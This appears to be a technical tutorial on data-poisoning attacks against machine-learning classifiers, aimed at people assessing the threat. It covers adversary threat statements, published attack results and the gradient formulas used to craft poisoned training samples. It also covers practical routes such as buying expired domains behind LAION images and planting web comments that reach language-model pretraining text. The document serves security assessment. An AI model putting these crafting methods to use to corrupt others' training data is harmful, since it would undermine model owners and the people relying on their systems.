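# Data poisoning with samples that pass inspection: adversary knowledge, surrogate models and target vulnerability

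## How a few training samples can change a model

Data poisoning is an attack on a machine-learning model through its training data. An adversary adds samples to a training set or alters existing ones, and someone else then trains a model on that set. If the attack works, the model makes errors that the adversary wanted. The adversary doesn't have to break into the computer that runs the model. In the variants that are hardest to assess, an expert could inspect every poisoned sample and find nothing to correct.

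A classifier with a single input is enough to show how this can happen.

### Training as minimising a loss

In supervised training, a learning algorithm searches for the model whose outputs best fit the labels of its training samples. For example, a spam filter might have a single input, $x$, the percentage of a message's words that appear on a list of sales words. Its training set has three legitimate messages, at 1, 2 and 3%, labeled −1, and three spam messages, at 7, 8 and 9%, labeled +1. The model is a straight line, $f(x) = wx + b$, and the filter classifies a message as spam when $f(x)$ is above zero. The value of $x$ where the line crosses zero is the decision boundary.

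The algorithm chooses two parameters, $w$ and $b$. The loss measures how badly a choice fits the labels. Here it is the squared difference between $f(x)$ and the label, averaged over the training samples. With both parameters at zero, the loss is 1. The gradient is the rate at which the loss changes as each parameter changes. It starts at −6 for $w$ and 0 for $b$, so raising $w$ by 0.01 should lower the loss by about 0.06. The true drop is 0.057, because the rate changes along the way. Gradient descent repeats small steps like this until no step lowers the loss. For the filter, that happens at $w = 0.31$ and $b = -1.55$, where the loss is 0.07 and the boundary lies at 5%, midway between the two groups. A large neural network has billions of parameters, but it is also trained by gradient descent.

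A flexible model can fit the accidents of its training set along with the pattern. Regularisation restrains this by adding a penalty on large parameters, so that the algorithm minimises

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(y_i - w x_i - b\right)^2 + \lambda w^2 ,$$

where $n$ is the number of samples, $y_i$ is the label of sample $i$ and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty. Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, describe training in general the same way, as minimising a loss on the training data plus a regularisation term. Model complexity is the capacity of a learning algorithm, at given settings, to fit its training data, and a larger $\lambda$ lowers it. With $\lambda = 20$ the filter's slope drops from 0.31 to 0.10. Its outputs now vary less from message to message, though the boundary stays at 5%.

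### What one added sample does

Suppose a spammer wants to get one particular message through, but 5.5% of its words are on the list, so the filter classifies it as spam. The spammer can't change the filter directly, but the filter's owner retrains it on incoming mail that users have sorted. So the spammer sends a pushier message, in which 20% of the words are sales words, and the users correctly mark it as spam.

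```
sales words (%)      1  2  3  4  5  6  7  8  9  ...  20
before               L  L  L     | T   S  S  S
after                L  L  L       T|  S  S  S       P

L legitimate   S spam   P poisoned sample (labelled spam)
T the message the spammer wants delivered   | boundary
```

The old line gives an output of 4.66 for the new message, whose label is 1, so the squared error is 13.4. The other six messages together contribute only 0.41. Minimizing the total error therefore flattens the line, which now crosses zero at 5.98%, and the spammer's message counts as legitimate. All six original messages are still classified correctly, so an owner who measures accuracy on them will see no change.

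The retrained filter is called the target model, and the 5.5% message is the target case. The poison budget, the number or share of training samples the adversary controls, is one sample in seven. The calculation also assumed that the spammer knew the six original messages. A spammer who did not could collect other mail, train a surrogate model on it as a stand-in for the filter, and use the surrogate to work out the poisoned sample. The spammer would then hope that the sample transfers, meaning that it also works against the target model.

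Regularisation changes the outcome, though not always for the better:

| Training set | Boundary without penalty | Boundary with λ = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Six original messages | 5.00% | 5.00% |
| Plus a 20% message labelled spam | 5.98% | 5.33% |
| Plus a 20% message labelled legitimate | 14.1% | 18.0% |

With the penalty, the correctly labelled sample no longer moves the boundary past the target case, so the attack fails. The wrongly labelled sample pushes the boundary beyond all three original spam messages even without the penalty, and adding the penalty pushes the boundary further.

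A sample's effect also depends on the loss. The pushy message, with 20% sales words, had an effect only because squared error grows when an output overshoots a correct label. A support vector machine (SVM), a classifier that places its boundary as far as possible from the nearest samples of both classes, uses a loss that is zero for any sample far enough on its correct side. Trained on the same six messages, an SVM also puts the boundary at 5%, and adding the pushy message would not move it. But adding a legitimate message with 5% sales words would move the SVM's boundary to 6%. That message could be a shop newsletter the recipient had signed up for, which would not look suspicious to anyone sorting mail.

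### Kinds of poisoning

The filter fails on half of its original messages when the 20% message has the wrong label. An availability attack is poisoning meant to raise a model's error on most inputs. When the label is right, the filter errs only on the target case and any others between 5 and 5.98%. A targeted attack is poisoning meant to change the prediction on one or a few chosen cases and leave the rest unchanged. Demontis and colleagues use the term "integrity" for it.

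A backdoor attack makes the model misbehave only when the input contains a chosen signal, called the trigger, such as a small patch in the corner of an image. Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, distinguish backdoor attacks from targeted attacks by what the adversary must do after training. In a targeted attack, the model gets the target case wrong without the adversary altering it. A backdoor works on any input that carries the trigger, so the adversary has to be able to put the trigger there.

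An adversary needs less access to add training samples than to alter existing ones. Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012) observed in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* that an attacker usually cannot access an existing training database but may be able to supply new data, for example through web repositories and decoy systems that collect malware for training. Han and colleagues instead had their adversary replace some of the existing images with slightly perturbed copies, which requires write access to the dataset or to something it draws on. Whether a published success rate applies to another system therefore depends partly on which kind of access the experiment allowed.

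*A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025) defines an attack as clean-label if a human labeller would judge every data point the attacker modified to be correctly labelled. *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets* (Zhu, 2019) points out that such an attack requires no control over the labelling, so it remains possible where the trainer's own staff assign every label. The definition covers only the label. The 20% message, for example, is clean-label but would still be an obvious outlier on any plot of the data. Experiments with people would be needed to show whether experts notice such samples in practice.

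Poisoned samples have become less conspicuous over time. Poisoning research from 2006 on dealt only with simple anomaly detectors until Biggio and colleagues attacked an SVM that told two handwritten digits apart, such as 7 and 1, after training on 100 images. In their example runs, a single added image raised the error rate from 2–5% to 15–20%. That image had a wrong label, and its shape had blurred towards the other digit. The adversary also knew the whole training set, an assumption that Biggio and colleagues called generally unrealistic. Fendley and colleagues date the first poisoning of a deep neural network to 2017, when an attacker used digital stickers on stop signs as the trigger. *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018) used poisoned images with correct labels. One was enough against a model built by transfer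 learning, which reuses a network already trained on other data, but the attack used about 50 when the training covered the whole network. Zhu extended the clean-label attack to networks that the adversary does not know, and *MetaPoison* (2020) reported the first clean-label success against networks trained from scratch.

### Getting samples into a training set

To poison a model, an adversary must get samples into somebody else's data, which can be cheap for the largest datasets. Many image collections are too big to hand out, so their maintainers publish a list of web addresses with captions, and each user downloads the images afresh. Domain names lapse when their owners stop paying, and anyone may then buy them and serve different images from the old addresses. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) counted the images on expired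 domains in ten such datasets. They calculated that an adversary could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M or COYO-700M, two collections of captioned images, for 60 US dollars. Based on the collections' sizes, that is roughly 41,000 and 75,000 images respectively. They also bought some of the domains, logged the requests, and found that users were still downloading LAION-400M at least ten times a month.

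Poisoning far less than 0.01% of a dataset can be enough to change a model. On a local copy of LAION-400M, Carlini and colleagues swapped 1,000 images, 0.00025% of the total, and left the captions unchanged because an attacker who buys domains cannot alter them. The model trained on this copy misclassified the chosen image in 60% of attempts. Attempts to make an image generator's safety filter flag a harmless picture as obscene succeeded more than 90% of the time. The swapped images did not have to look innocent, because nobody checks a collection of that size by hand. These rates may not hold where someone does inspect the data.

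The study did not poison any public dataset. The purchased domains returned an error message for every image request, and a search for traces of earlier attackers found none. *Data Poisoning Primer* (Hershkovitz, 2026) nevertheless lists "Wikipedia and LAION attacks" from 2023 among real-world cases. This may refer to the study, which also showed that a malicious Wikipedia edit can remain in an archived snapshot after the live page is corrected. If so, the primer presents a demonstration as a real attack. Six of the ten datasets have since adopted integrity checks, which compare each download with a fingerprint of the original file. Three large datasets that appeared after the paper's first release did not include such fingerprints.

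The count of expired domains dates from August 2022, and newer measurements look at other routes. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, asked how often a comment left on an ordinary web page would end up in the training text of a language model. They sampled about 182,000 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web that supplies most such text, and multiplied three shares:

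- 3.4% of the pages had comments;
- 71.9% of the comments they inserted survived the conversion of the page to plain text;
- 5.5% of the pages with surviving comments passed the quality filters.

The product is 0.13% of pages, about twice Wikipedia's share of Dolma 3, the open training corpus whose filters Graf and colleagues used. Most of the reduction comes from pages that have no comments; about 4% of the comments placed would get through. The estimate is probably high, because the researchers inserted their comments into stored copies of pages, where no spam protection could block them. It also reflects only one set of filters. Advertisements also put a stranger's words on other people's pages, but they were useless for this purpose because Common Crawl stores a page before its advertisements load.

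Some evidence also comes from outside the laboratory. Opponents of AI run sites meant to spoil training data or to trap crawlers, the programs that collect web pages, in endless generated text. In *Anti-AI in the Wild*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) searched Common Crawl for the output of eight such sites and found 564 distinct documents from three of them between January and June 2026. Only 14 came from a service whose purpose is poisoning; the rest were filler from crawler traps. They also searched more than 443 million documents in FineWeb, a released training corpus, and found one page from a trap. These amounts are tiny, and nobody has shown that they changed a model. They do show that people who want to interfere with training can get material into a real corpus without special access.

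The adversary has to get samples into the training data and also keep them from being removed, which limits how much they can change the model. If the spammer had sent a message with 12% sales words instead of 20%, it would have looked less odd, but the boundary would have moved only to 5.40% and the 5.5% message would still have gone to the spam folder. An assessor therefore has to ask how much damage a given adversary could do with samples that nobody would remove.

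## Stating what the adversary knows and controls

An assessment begins with a written threat statement describing what the adversary wants, knows and can change. Demontis and colleagues call these the goal, the knowledge and the capability. The goal determines what counts as a success, while the knowledge and capability determine whether a success rate from one test applies to another system. The spammer, for example, knew the six training messages, the word list and the loss, and could rely on users to mark the new message as spam.

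### The four parts of knowledge

Demontis and colleagues write the adversary's knowledge as

$$\kappa = (\mathcal{D}, \mathcal{X}, f, \mathbf{w}).$$

Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the training data, $\mathcal{X}$ is the set of features the model takes as input, $f$ is the learning algorithm with the loss it minimises, and $\mathbf{w}$ is the trained parameters. For the spam filter, $\mathcal{D}$ is the six messages, $\mathcal{X}$ is the percentage of sales words, $f$ is fitting a line by least squares, and $\mathbf{w}$ is the slope of 0.31 and the intercept of −1.55.

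A white-box adversary knows all four. A black-box adversary, as Demontis and colleagues define the term, has

$$\hat\kappa = (\hat{\mathcal{D}}, \mathcal{X}, \hat f, \hat{\mathbf{w}}),$$

where a hat marks a substitute: similar data, an algorithm of the adversary's choice and the parameters of the resulting surrogate model. The feature set has no hat, so even the black-box adversary knows what the target model takes as input. But this adversary can't send inputs to the target model and study its answers.

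The four parts overlap. A spammer who knows the first three can refit the line and get the same slope and intercept. But a neural network usually starts from random parameters, so retraining it on the same data gives a similar but not identical model.

A wrong guess about any of the first three parts can mislead the spammer, who again wants to get the 5.5% message through by sending a pushy one:

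| The spammer's mistake | Boundary the spammer expects | Boundary after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Training data: thinks the old spam is at 6, 7 and 8%, not 7, 8 and 9% | 5.46% | 5.98% |
| Features: counts 20% sales words in the pushy message, but the filter's list gives 12% | 5.98% | 5.40% |
| Algorithm: assumes no penalty, but λ = 20 | 5.98% | 5.33% |

A spammer with the wrong word list or penalty expects the attack to work, but it fails. If the training data is wrong, the spammer expects the attack to fail narrowly and might give up on it, even though it would have worked.

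### Grading the gaps

Most real adversaries fall between white-box and black-box. A commercial malware detector, for instance, may use a published architecture, private data and a mixture of known and secret features. *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?* (Suciu, Mărginean and colleagues, 2018) proposed a finer description for such cases, based on features, algorithms, instances and leverage (FAIL). The first three cover how much the adversary knows about the input features, the learning algorithm (including the learned parameters) and the training samples. Leverage is the set of features that the adversary can alter, which may be smaller than the set it can read.

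Suciu and colleagues reviewed nine published attacks, some on training data and some on trained models. Six of them did not specify the adversary's leverage, meaning which features the adversary could alter.

The researchers built a targeted clean-label attack called StingRay to measure how much each gap in the adversary's knowledge or leverage weakens an attack. StingRay starts from samples that already have the label the adversary wants and copies some of the target case's features into them. The researchers tested it on two main systems. One was a neural network for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten classes, with 100 target cases and at most 64 poisoned images for each. The other was a linear SVM trained on Drebin, a collection of about 123,000 Android apps, with 1,717 attacks and at most 425 poisoned apps in each, or 0.5% of the training set. In each test, the adversary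 had a particular gap and used a surrogate model to calculate the poisoned samples. The table gives the share of attacks that looked successful on the surrogate and also worked on the target model.

| What the adversary lacked | Image classifier | Malware classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (white-box) | 70% | 50% |
| Knowledge of some features | 63–71% | 3–12% |
| The exact algorithm or its settings | 65–67% | 33–35% |
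| Part of the training data | 68% | 27% |
| Part or all of the training data, with similar data added | 62–69% | 21–29% |
| Control over some features | 70–78% | 32% |

Not knowing all the features weakened the attack most on the malware classifier. When the adversary knew 20% of the features, 79% of attacks succeeded on the surrogate but only 3% succeeded on the target model. With 60% of the features known, 12% succeeded on the target model. Suciu and colleagues explain that a surrogate trained on so few features was a very poor approximation of the real classifier. They conclude that keeping features secret may be a workable defence for a system like this, but that hiding a neural network's architecture adds little protection.

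The gaps tested in the adversary's knowledge were small for images, so the results may look worse for the defender than they are when they show that no gap made much difference. To hide features, the researchers cropped the border of each picture, and they note that the outer regions are less specific to an image. In the test with similar data, the adversary still had 80% of the real training images, so the results can't show how well StingRay would work for an adversary who had none of them. In the corresponding test on the malware classifier, the adversary had none of the real training apps.

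Limited knowledge can further weaken an adversary whose control is already limited. On the malware classifier, an adversary who could alter only the entries in an app's manifest, the file that lists its permissions and components, succeeded in 32% of attacks when the surrogate was trained on the full training set. The rate fell to 16% when the surrogate was trained on 8,514 apps, and to 12% with 851 apps.

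Two smaller systems show that leverage can matter a lot even when the adversary has full knowledge. One uses tweets and public databases to predict which software flaws attackers will exploit. The adversary could post tweets about flaws already in the data but could not add new flaws or edit the databases, and 6% of the attacks succeeded. The other system predicts data breaches from signs such as an organisation's presence on blacklists. Attacks on it succeeded 5% of the time in the scenario with limited leverage and 63% of the time in the other scenario.

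### What published attacks assume

Neither description has a separate entry for who assigns the labels, although this can determine whether an attack is trivial. Shafahi and colleagues point out that an adversary who controls the labels can add the target case itself to the training data with the wrong label and let the model memorise it. Such control is unrealistic where human reviewers or an outside process, such as a set of antivirus engines, assign the labels.

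A statement also has to specify how much of the training process the adversary controls. Fendley and colleagues use the term "model poisoning" for attacks in which the adversary changes the training procedure and hands over the finished model. Control over training can also be partial. In the StingRay tests on images, poisoned samples made up between 12.5% and 100% of each batch, the small group of samples that the algorithm processes in one step. Shafahi and colleagues, two of whom also worked on StingRay, criticise this as possibly unrealistic.

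Poison Frogs assumes that the adversary knows the model and its parameters but not the training data. The paper defends this assumption by noting that many developers reuse a few public networks, such as ResNet and Inception, to extract features. The argument is strongest when the developer freezes the public network and trains only a final layer, because the adversary can then download almost the entire target model.

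Guo and Liu, in *Practical Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, object that an adversary often can't get such information or would have to pay too much for it. Their attack, BlackCard, uses no knowledge of the target model's structure, parameters or training data, though the adversary must know what task the model performs and which classes it distinguishes. By contrast, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, assume an adversary who knows the clean training set, the architecture, the training scheme and the fact that the target case is in the test set.

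| Attack | Training data | Model | Who sets the labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop-sign backdoor (2017) | Known | Adversary trains it | Adversary |
| Biggio and colleagues' SVM attack | Known | Known | Adversary |
| Xu and colleagues' test setting | Known | Architecture and training scheme known | Original labels stay |
| Poison Frogs | Unknown | Structure and parameters known | Reviewer or outside process |
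| StingRay | Varies by test | Varies by test | Reviewer or outside process |
| BlackCard | Unknown | Unknown, apart from task and classes | Reviewer or outside process |

For a backdoor attack, the threat model should also state what the adversary must know to design the trigger. *Checkerboard* (2026) describes a clean-label attack whose trigger comes from a formula based on general properties of natural images. The adversary can work out the trigger without seeing any training images, so keeping them secret would not prevent this step. The adversary then needs only samples from the class that they want the model to wrongly predict.

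### Worst case or realistic case

Xu and colleagues chose a white-box adversary because attacks through a surrogate are much less successful, and they wanted to measure the strongest threat a defender could face. Demontis and colleagues give a similar reason, describing white-box tests as a worst-case evaluation that yields upper bounds on the damage. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) assumes an adversary who also knows the parameters at every training step and can change the objective during training. This is the right adversary to assume for a proof of safety, because if an adversary with that much knowledge cannot succeed, neither can one with less, provided that both can make the same changes to the data.

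The argument against assuming white-box knowledge is that few real adversaries have it. Suciu and colleagues note that most security-critical systems use proprietary models, and warn that overestimating the adversary in a test gives an inaccurate picture of the threat. Their results support this. The image and malware classifiers were 20 points apart under white-box attack, but about 60 points apart when the adversary lacked some of the features. An owner who could afford to protect only one classifier would learn more from the second comparison.

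Whether to test against a white-box adversary or a realistic one depends mainly on how the owner will use the result. Ruling an attack out requires the white-box test, because secrets leak and then no longer protect the system. The owner needs a realistic adversary when deciding which system to protect first. It seems best to run both tests where possible, since the difference between their results estimates how much of the system's safety depends on secrecy.

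A white-box result is an upper bound only if the attack makes the best use of what the adversary knows, so a low white-box rate may mean that the attack was weak. StingRay apparently did not make the best use of that knowledge on images, where it succeeded in 70% of white-box attempts but in up to 78% when the adversary could alter fewer pixels. With 100 target cases the difference could be chance, though Suciu and colleagues suggest that smaller changes made the samples less conspicuous as a group.

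"Worst case" may also refer to knowledge alone. The adversary in Xu and colleagues' work knows nearly everything, but can't change any label and can typically alter only about 1% of the training images, by amounts people can't see. *Exact Certification* also considers an adversary who replaces samples with arbitrary ones. Both adversaries are white-box, so the threat statement also has to specify the permitted changes and the poison budget.

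### Knowledge that slips into a black-box test

The label "black-box" does not fully specify what the adversary knows. Suciu and colleagues found that one study used it for an adversary who knew the full feature representation, and another for an adversary who had only the raw data. Testers can also accidentally give the adversary knowledge through the way they build the surrogate.

Pretrained weights can easily give a supposedly ignorant adversary knowledge of the target model. BlackCard begins with a pretrained model for a similar task, and Guo and Liu's definition allows the target model to be pretrained too. If a tester starts the surrogate and the target model from the same downloaded network, the surrogate has the target model's parameters, or at least their starting values. The test may still be realistic, because a real adversary could guess which public network the developer used,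 but the statement should then name that network as something the adversary knows.

A test can also assume, without stating it, that the adversary knows the training data. The owner's testers already have the real training set, and using it for the surrogate is easier than collecting another. If the surrogate has a different architecture but the same data, the test covers only an adversary who doesn't know the algorithm. On the malware classifier, StingRay's success rate was 33–35% for that adversary and 21–29% for one who had only similar data. Testers may also assume knowledge of the training procedure, since Fendley and colleagues note that many papers on data poisoning do.

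### A statement for an Android malware classifier

Suppose a phone maker trains a linear SVM to recognise malicious apps. It collects about 85,000 apps from public stores and labels them with ten antivirus engines. Its threat statement might read:

| Item | Statement |
|---|---|
| Goal | Targeted: the classifier accepts one malicious app, and its overall accuracy barely changes |
| Target case | An app the adversary wrote, which stays as it is |
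| Training data | The adversary has about 8,500 of the apps, from the same stores |
| Features | All known, because the maker has published the list |
| Algorithm | Linear SVM, with known settings |
| Learned parameters | Unknown |
| Leverage | The adversary can add manifest entries to harmless apps, but can't change features taken from the code |
| Labels | Malicious if at least two of the ten engines detect the app, otherwise benign |
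| Poison budget | 425 apps, 0.5% of the training set |
| Success | After retraining, the classifier labels the target case benign |

A paper has to state its labeling rule exactly. Suciu and colleagues report that the Drebin collection counts an app as malicious when two of ten antivirus engines detect it, while Demontis and colleagues put the threshold at five. The higher threshold would let more poisoned apps pass as benign.

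Suciu and colleagues also checked whether altered apps would keep the label the adversary needs. They added manifest entries from target cases to harmless apps and submitted 19,632 of the results to VirusTotal, a service that runs files through many antivirus engines. For 7,785 of these, VirusTotal labelled the original app malicious although Drebin had labelled it benign, probably because the engines had improved since then. Of the other 11,847 altered apps, 89% were labelled benign. An adversary who starts with apps that are still considered harmless should therefore expect to lose about one poisoned app in nine. StingRay's adversary releases every sample without checking, but a more careful one could submit them to VirusTotal first and release only those labelled benign. The phone maker should state which adversary it assumes.

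The closest published result is StingRay's 16%, achieved with 8,514 apps and changes to the manifest alone. If the phone maker's testers trained the surrogate on all 85,000 apps, the comparable figure would be 32%, which assumes an adversary with ten times as much data. They should collect the surrogate's apps from the stores, as the adversary would. A separate white-box run, in which the testers can change every feature, would show how much the maker is relying on limits on what the adversary knows and controls. The comparable StingRay figure for that run is 50%.

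## Calculating the worst case: how a poisoned sample is optimised

The spammer could find a working message by trying a few percentages, because the filter has only one input. An image has thousands of pixel values, so trial and error would take far too long. An adversary with white-box knowledge can instead start from an ordinary sample, calculate which small change would do the most damage after retraining, make that change and repeat. An assessor who wants a white-box result has to do the same calculation well.

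### Two levels

The adversary chooses the poisoned sample, but the owner's training then chooses the parameters. This makes poisoning an optimisation problem with another one inside it. For an availability attack with one poisoned sample, Demontis and colleagues write it in essentially this form:

$$\max_{x_p}\; L(\mathcal{D}_{\text{val}}, w^*) \quad \text{such that} \quad w^* \in \arg\min_{w}\; J(\mathcal{D}_{\text{tr}} \cup \{(x_p, y_p)\},\, w).$$

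The inner level, on the right, is ordinary training on the clean data and the poisoned sample together, where $J$ is the training objective (the loss plus any penalty) and $w^*$ the resulting parameters. In the outer level, the adversary keeps the label $y_p$ fixed and looks for the input $x_p$ that maximises the trained model's loss $L$ on validation data, which are clean samples kept out of training. In a targeted attack, the adversary instead minimises the loss on the target case, calculated with the wrong label they want the model to predict.

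Evaluating a single candidate for $x_p$ means retraining the model, so the adversary needs a way to predict the result without retraining for every possible change.

### The poisoning gradient

The poisoning gradient is the rate at which the trained model's validation loss changes as the poisoned sample moves. Its derivation starts from the fact that once training has converged, no small change to the parameters lowers the training objective any further, so

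$$\nabla_w J(x_p, w^*) = 0.$$

If the adversary moves $x_p$ slightly, the parameters must also move, so that this gradient is zero again after retraining. The two effects on it have to cancel:

$$\nabla_{x_p}\nabla_w J + \left(\frac{\partial w^*}{\partial x_p}\right)^{\!\top} \nabla_w^2 J = 0.$$

Solving for the movement of the parameters and multiplying by its effect on the validation loss gives the poisoning gradient:

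$$\nabla_{x_p} L = -\,(\nabla_{x_p}\nabla_w J)\,(\nabla_w^2 J)^{-1}\,\nabla_w L.$$

From right to left, the terms are:

- $\nabla_w L$, the change in validation loss as each parameter changes;
- $(\nabla_w^2 J)^{-1}$, the inverse of the second-derivative matrix, which converts a pull on the parameters into the distance they move. The second derivatives measure how sharply the training objective curves. Where it is nearly flat, a weak pull moves the parameters a long way. A penalty adds curvature, which is one way regularisation affects the gradient;
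- $\nabla_{x_p}\nabla_w J$, the change in the poisoned sample's pull on each parameter as the sample moves.

The formula requires a smooth training objective and an invertible matrix. Demontis and colleagues also point out that training may have more than one solution, in which case the formula describes only the one the calculation started from.

The adversary moves the sample a step along the gradient, brings it back into the permitted range if it has left, then retrains the model and recalculates the gradient. Demontis and colleagues allowed up to 1,000 steps, though the loss usually stopped rising after about a hundred. The adversary can optimise several poisoned samples one at a time.

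### An example with one weight

Ridge regression is the penalised least squares already used for the spam filter. Suppose the model is $f(x) = wx$, with no intercept, the training samples are (1, 1) and (2, 2), and the penalty is 1. The adversary adds a sample $(x, -1)$ and can choose $x$. Training minimises

$$J = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[(w-1)^2 + (2w-2)^2 + (wx+1)^2 + w^2\right].$$

This objective adds up the errors, whereas the spam filter's averaged them, so the two penalties are not on the same scale. Setting the derivative with respect to $w$ to zero gives

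$$w = \frac{5-x}{6+x^2}.$$

The validation sample is (1, 1), with half the squared error as its loss, $L = \tfrac{1}{2}(w-1)^2$.

| Poisoned input $x$ | Weight | Validation loss | Poisoning gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| No poisoned sample | 0.833 | 0.014 | – |
| −3 | 0.533 | 0.109 | −0.068 |
| −1 | 0.857 | 0.010 | −0.015 |
| 1 | 0.571 | 0.092 | 0.131 |
| 3 | 0.133 | 0.376 | 0.104 |

At $x = 1$, the derivative of the validation loss with respect to the weight is $w - 1 = -0.429$. The second derivative of the training objective with respect to the weight is $6 + x^2 = 7$, and the mixed derivative is $2xw + 1 = 2.143$. The poisoning gradient is therefore $-2.143 \times \tfrac{1}{7} \times (-0.429) = 0.131$.

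The derivative is positive, so the adversary should increase $x$. From its size, we predict that moving $x$ from 1 to 1.1 will raise the validation loss by 0.013, and retraining gives a rise of 0.0135. The assessor can use the same derivative to estimate how much the damage depends on the limit set for the adversary. If the threat statement allows inputs up to 1.1 instead of 1, the adversary can do about 15% more damage.

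The gradient measures how fast the loss changes with $x$, not the total damage. It is smaller at $x = 3$ than at $x = 1$, although the loss at $x = 3$ is four times as high. It is zero at about $x = 10.6$, where the weight has fallen to −0.05 and the loss is at its highest possible value. An assessor who saw only a gradient near zero might mistake the worst possible sample for a harmless one.

The formula also does not account for whether the label is plausible. The clean samples follow $y = x$, so the label −1 is plainly wrong at $x = 1$. A clean-label attack has to rule out such samples, and the image attacks below usually do so by limiting how far each pixel may change.

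### Why the calculation fails for deep networks

The exact gradient is practical to compute for linear models. Demontis and colleagues give formulas for SVMs and logistic regression, so the phone maker's testers could use one of these for their white-box run. A manifest entry is either present or absent, so they would have to convert the result into whole entries and check that the converted sample still works.

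A network with ten million parameters has a second-derivative matrix with 100 trillion entries. The adversary can approximate the product without storing the matrix, but the derivation also assumes that training has reached an isolated minimum. Deep networks usually have many solutions that fit the training data about equally well, and the owner may stop training before reaching any of them. Which solution the network approaches depends on its random starting parameters and the order of the samples, neither of which the adversary normally knows.

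Another option is to differentiate through the whole training run, treating it as one long formula. *MetaPoison* estimates that such a run takes about 100,000 steps in its setting and notes that numerical error grows with each step. The poisoned samples would also be fitted to that one run, but they have to work in a run the adversary hasn't seen. Researchers have therefore replaced the exact problem with easier ones.

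### Using the features of a fixed network

The last layer of an image classifier is usually linear, and the layers before it convert an image into a list of numbers, its features. If the owner reuses a public network and retrains only the last layer, the features of every image are known in advance. Shafahi and colleagues used this in Poison Frogs. Their method, feature collision, finds a poisoned image $p$ by solving

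$$p = \arg\min_{x}\; \lVert f(x) - f(t)\rVert^2 + \beta\,\lVert x - b\rVert^2 .$$

Here $t$ is the target case, $b$ is an ordinary image from the class the adversary wants the model to predict, and $f$ gives an image's features. The first term moves the poisoned image's features onto those of the target case. The second keeps its pixels close to the ordinary image, so that a person still gives it that image's label. $\beta$ sets the balance between the two terms. During retraining, the last layer learns to put the poisoned image in its labelled class. The target case has almost the same features, so the model puts it in that class too.

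Shafahi and colleagues tested this on a classifier that tells dogs from fish. They used each of 1,099 test images in turn as the target, with one poisoned image per attack, and every attack succeeded. The task made this easier because the last layer had 2,048 adjustable weights and only 1,801 training images to fit, so it could fit the poisoned image whatever its features were.

Feature collision became less effective when the owner retrained the whole network, because the early layers learned to distinguish the poisoned image from the target case and the collision disappeared. To prevent this, Shafahi and colleagues blended a faint copy of the target case into each of 50 poisoned images. The attack then succeeded about 60% of the time for one pair of classes.

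Even with a fixed last layer to aim at, a collision can fail if the poisoned image lands slightly away from the target. Suppose that images have a single feature, the target case is at 5 and the poisoned image lands at 5.2. The retrained boundary could fall between them. If the adversary instead places one poisoned image at 3 and another at 7, the target is midway between them, so a linear classifier's output at 5 is the average of its outputs at 3 and 7. Any boundary that puts both poisoned images in the intended class must therefore put the target case there too.

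Zhu's attack, Convex Polytope, applies this idea to many features at once. In the formula given by Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2020), in *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, it looks for poisoned images $x_j$ and weights $c_j$ that minimise

$$\frac{1}{2}\,\frac{\lVert f(t) - \sum_j c_j f(x_j)\rVert^2}{\lVert f(t)\rVert^2}, \qquad c_j \ge 0, \quad \sum_j c_j = 1,$$

while no pixel moves more than a set distance from the original image. At the minimum, the target case lies inside the region that the poisoned images enclose, or as near to it as the pixel limit allows. When Schwarzschild and colleagues rebuilt one of Zhu's experiments, with five poisoned images and a retrained last layer, 88% of attacks succeeded. A later variant, Bullseye Polytope, aims to put the target case at the centre of the enclosed region, so that it is more likely to stay inside if the target model's features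 differ a little from the surrogate's.

### Following the training process

A network trained from random parameters has no fixed features to aim at. For this case MetaPoison returns to the two-level problem but follows training for only a couple of steps. With parameters $\theta$ and step size $\alpha$, it calculates

$$\theta_1 = \theta_0 - \alpha\nabla_\theta J(\theta_0), \qquad \theta_2 = \theta_1 - \alpha\nabla_\theta J(\theta_1),$$

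and then changes the poisoned images in the direction that most lowers the loss on the target case at $\theta_2$, calculated with the wrong label.

The ridge example shows why two training steps can be enough to approximate the poisoning gradient. Starting from the clean weight of 0.833, with a step size of 0.1 and the poisoned sample at $x = 1$, differentiating through one step gives a gradient of 0.093. Two steps give 0.126, close to the exact 0.131. The approximation is much less reliable for a network, because two steps cover only a tiny part of its training. MetaPoison therefore averages the calculation over 24 surrogate models at different stages of training and periodically restarts them from new random parameters.

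With a poison budget of 1% on CIFAR-10, MetaPoison succeeded in 40–90% of attempts against networks trained from scratch, depending on the architecture and classes, while feature collision never succeeded. With a budget of 0.5%, MetaPoison also succeeded in more than 15% of attempts against Google's Cloud AutoML, a commercial service that hides its models from users.

The calculation was expensive. Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2020), in *Witches' Brew*, estimated that it cost as much as about 8,900 passes through the training data. Their alternative, gradient matching, uses one trained surrogate model and doesn't simulate any training steps. Adding the target case with the wrong label would pull the parameters in a certain direction. Gradient matching changes correctly labelled images until, together, they pull in nearly the same direction. It minimises

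$$1 - \frac{\langle g_t,\, g_p\rangle}{\lVert g_t\rVert\,\lVert g_p\rVert},$$

where $g_t$ is the gradient of the loss on the target case with the wrong label and $g_p$ is the sum of the poisoned images' gradients with their correct labels. The fraction is the cosine of the angle between them.

For example, in a model with two parameters, let $g_t$ be (3, 4) and $g_p$ be (4, 3). The cosine is 24/25, or 0.96. One training step on the poisoned images with a learning rate of 0.01 lowers the adversary's loss by about 0.24, compared with 0.25 for a step on the mislabelled target case.

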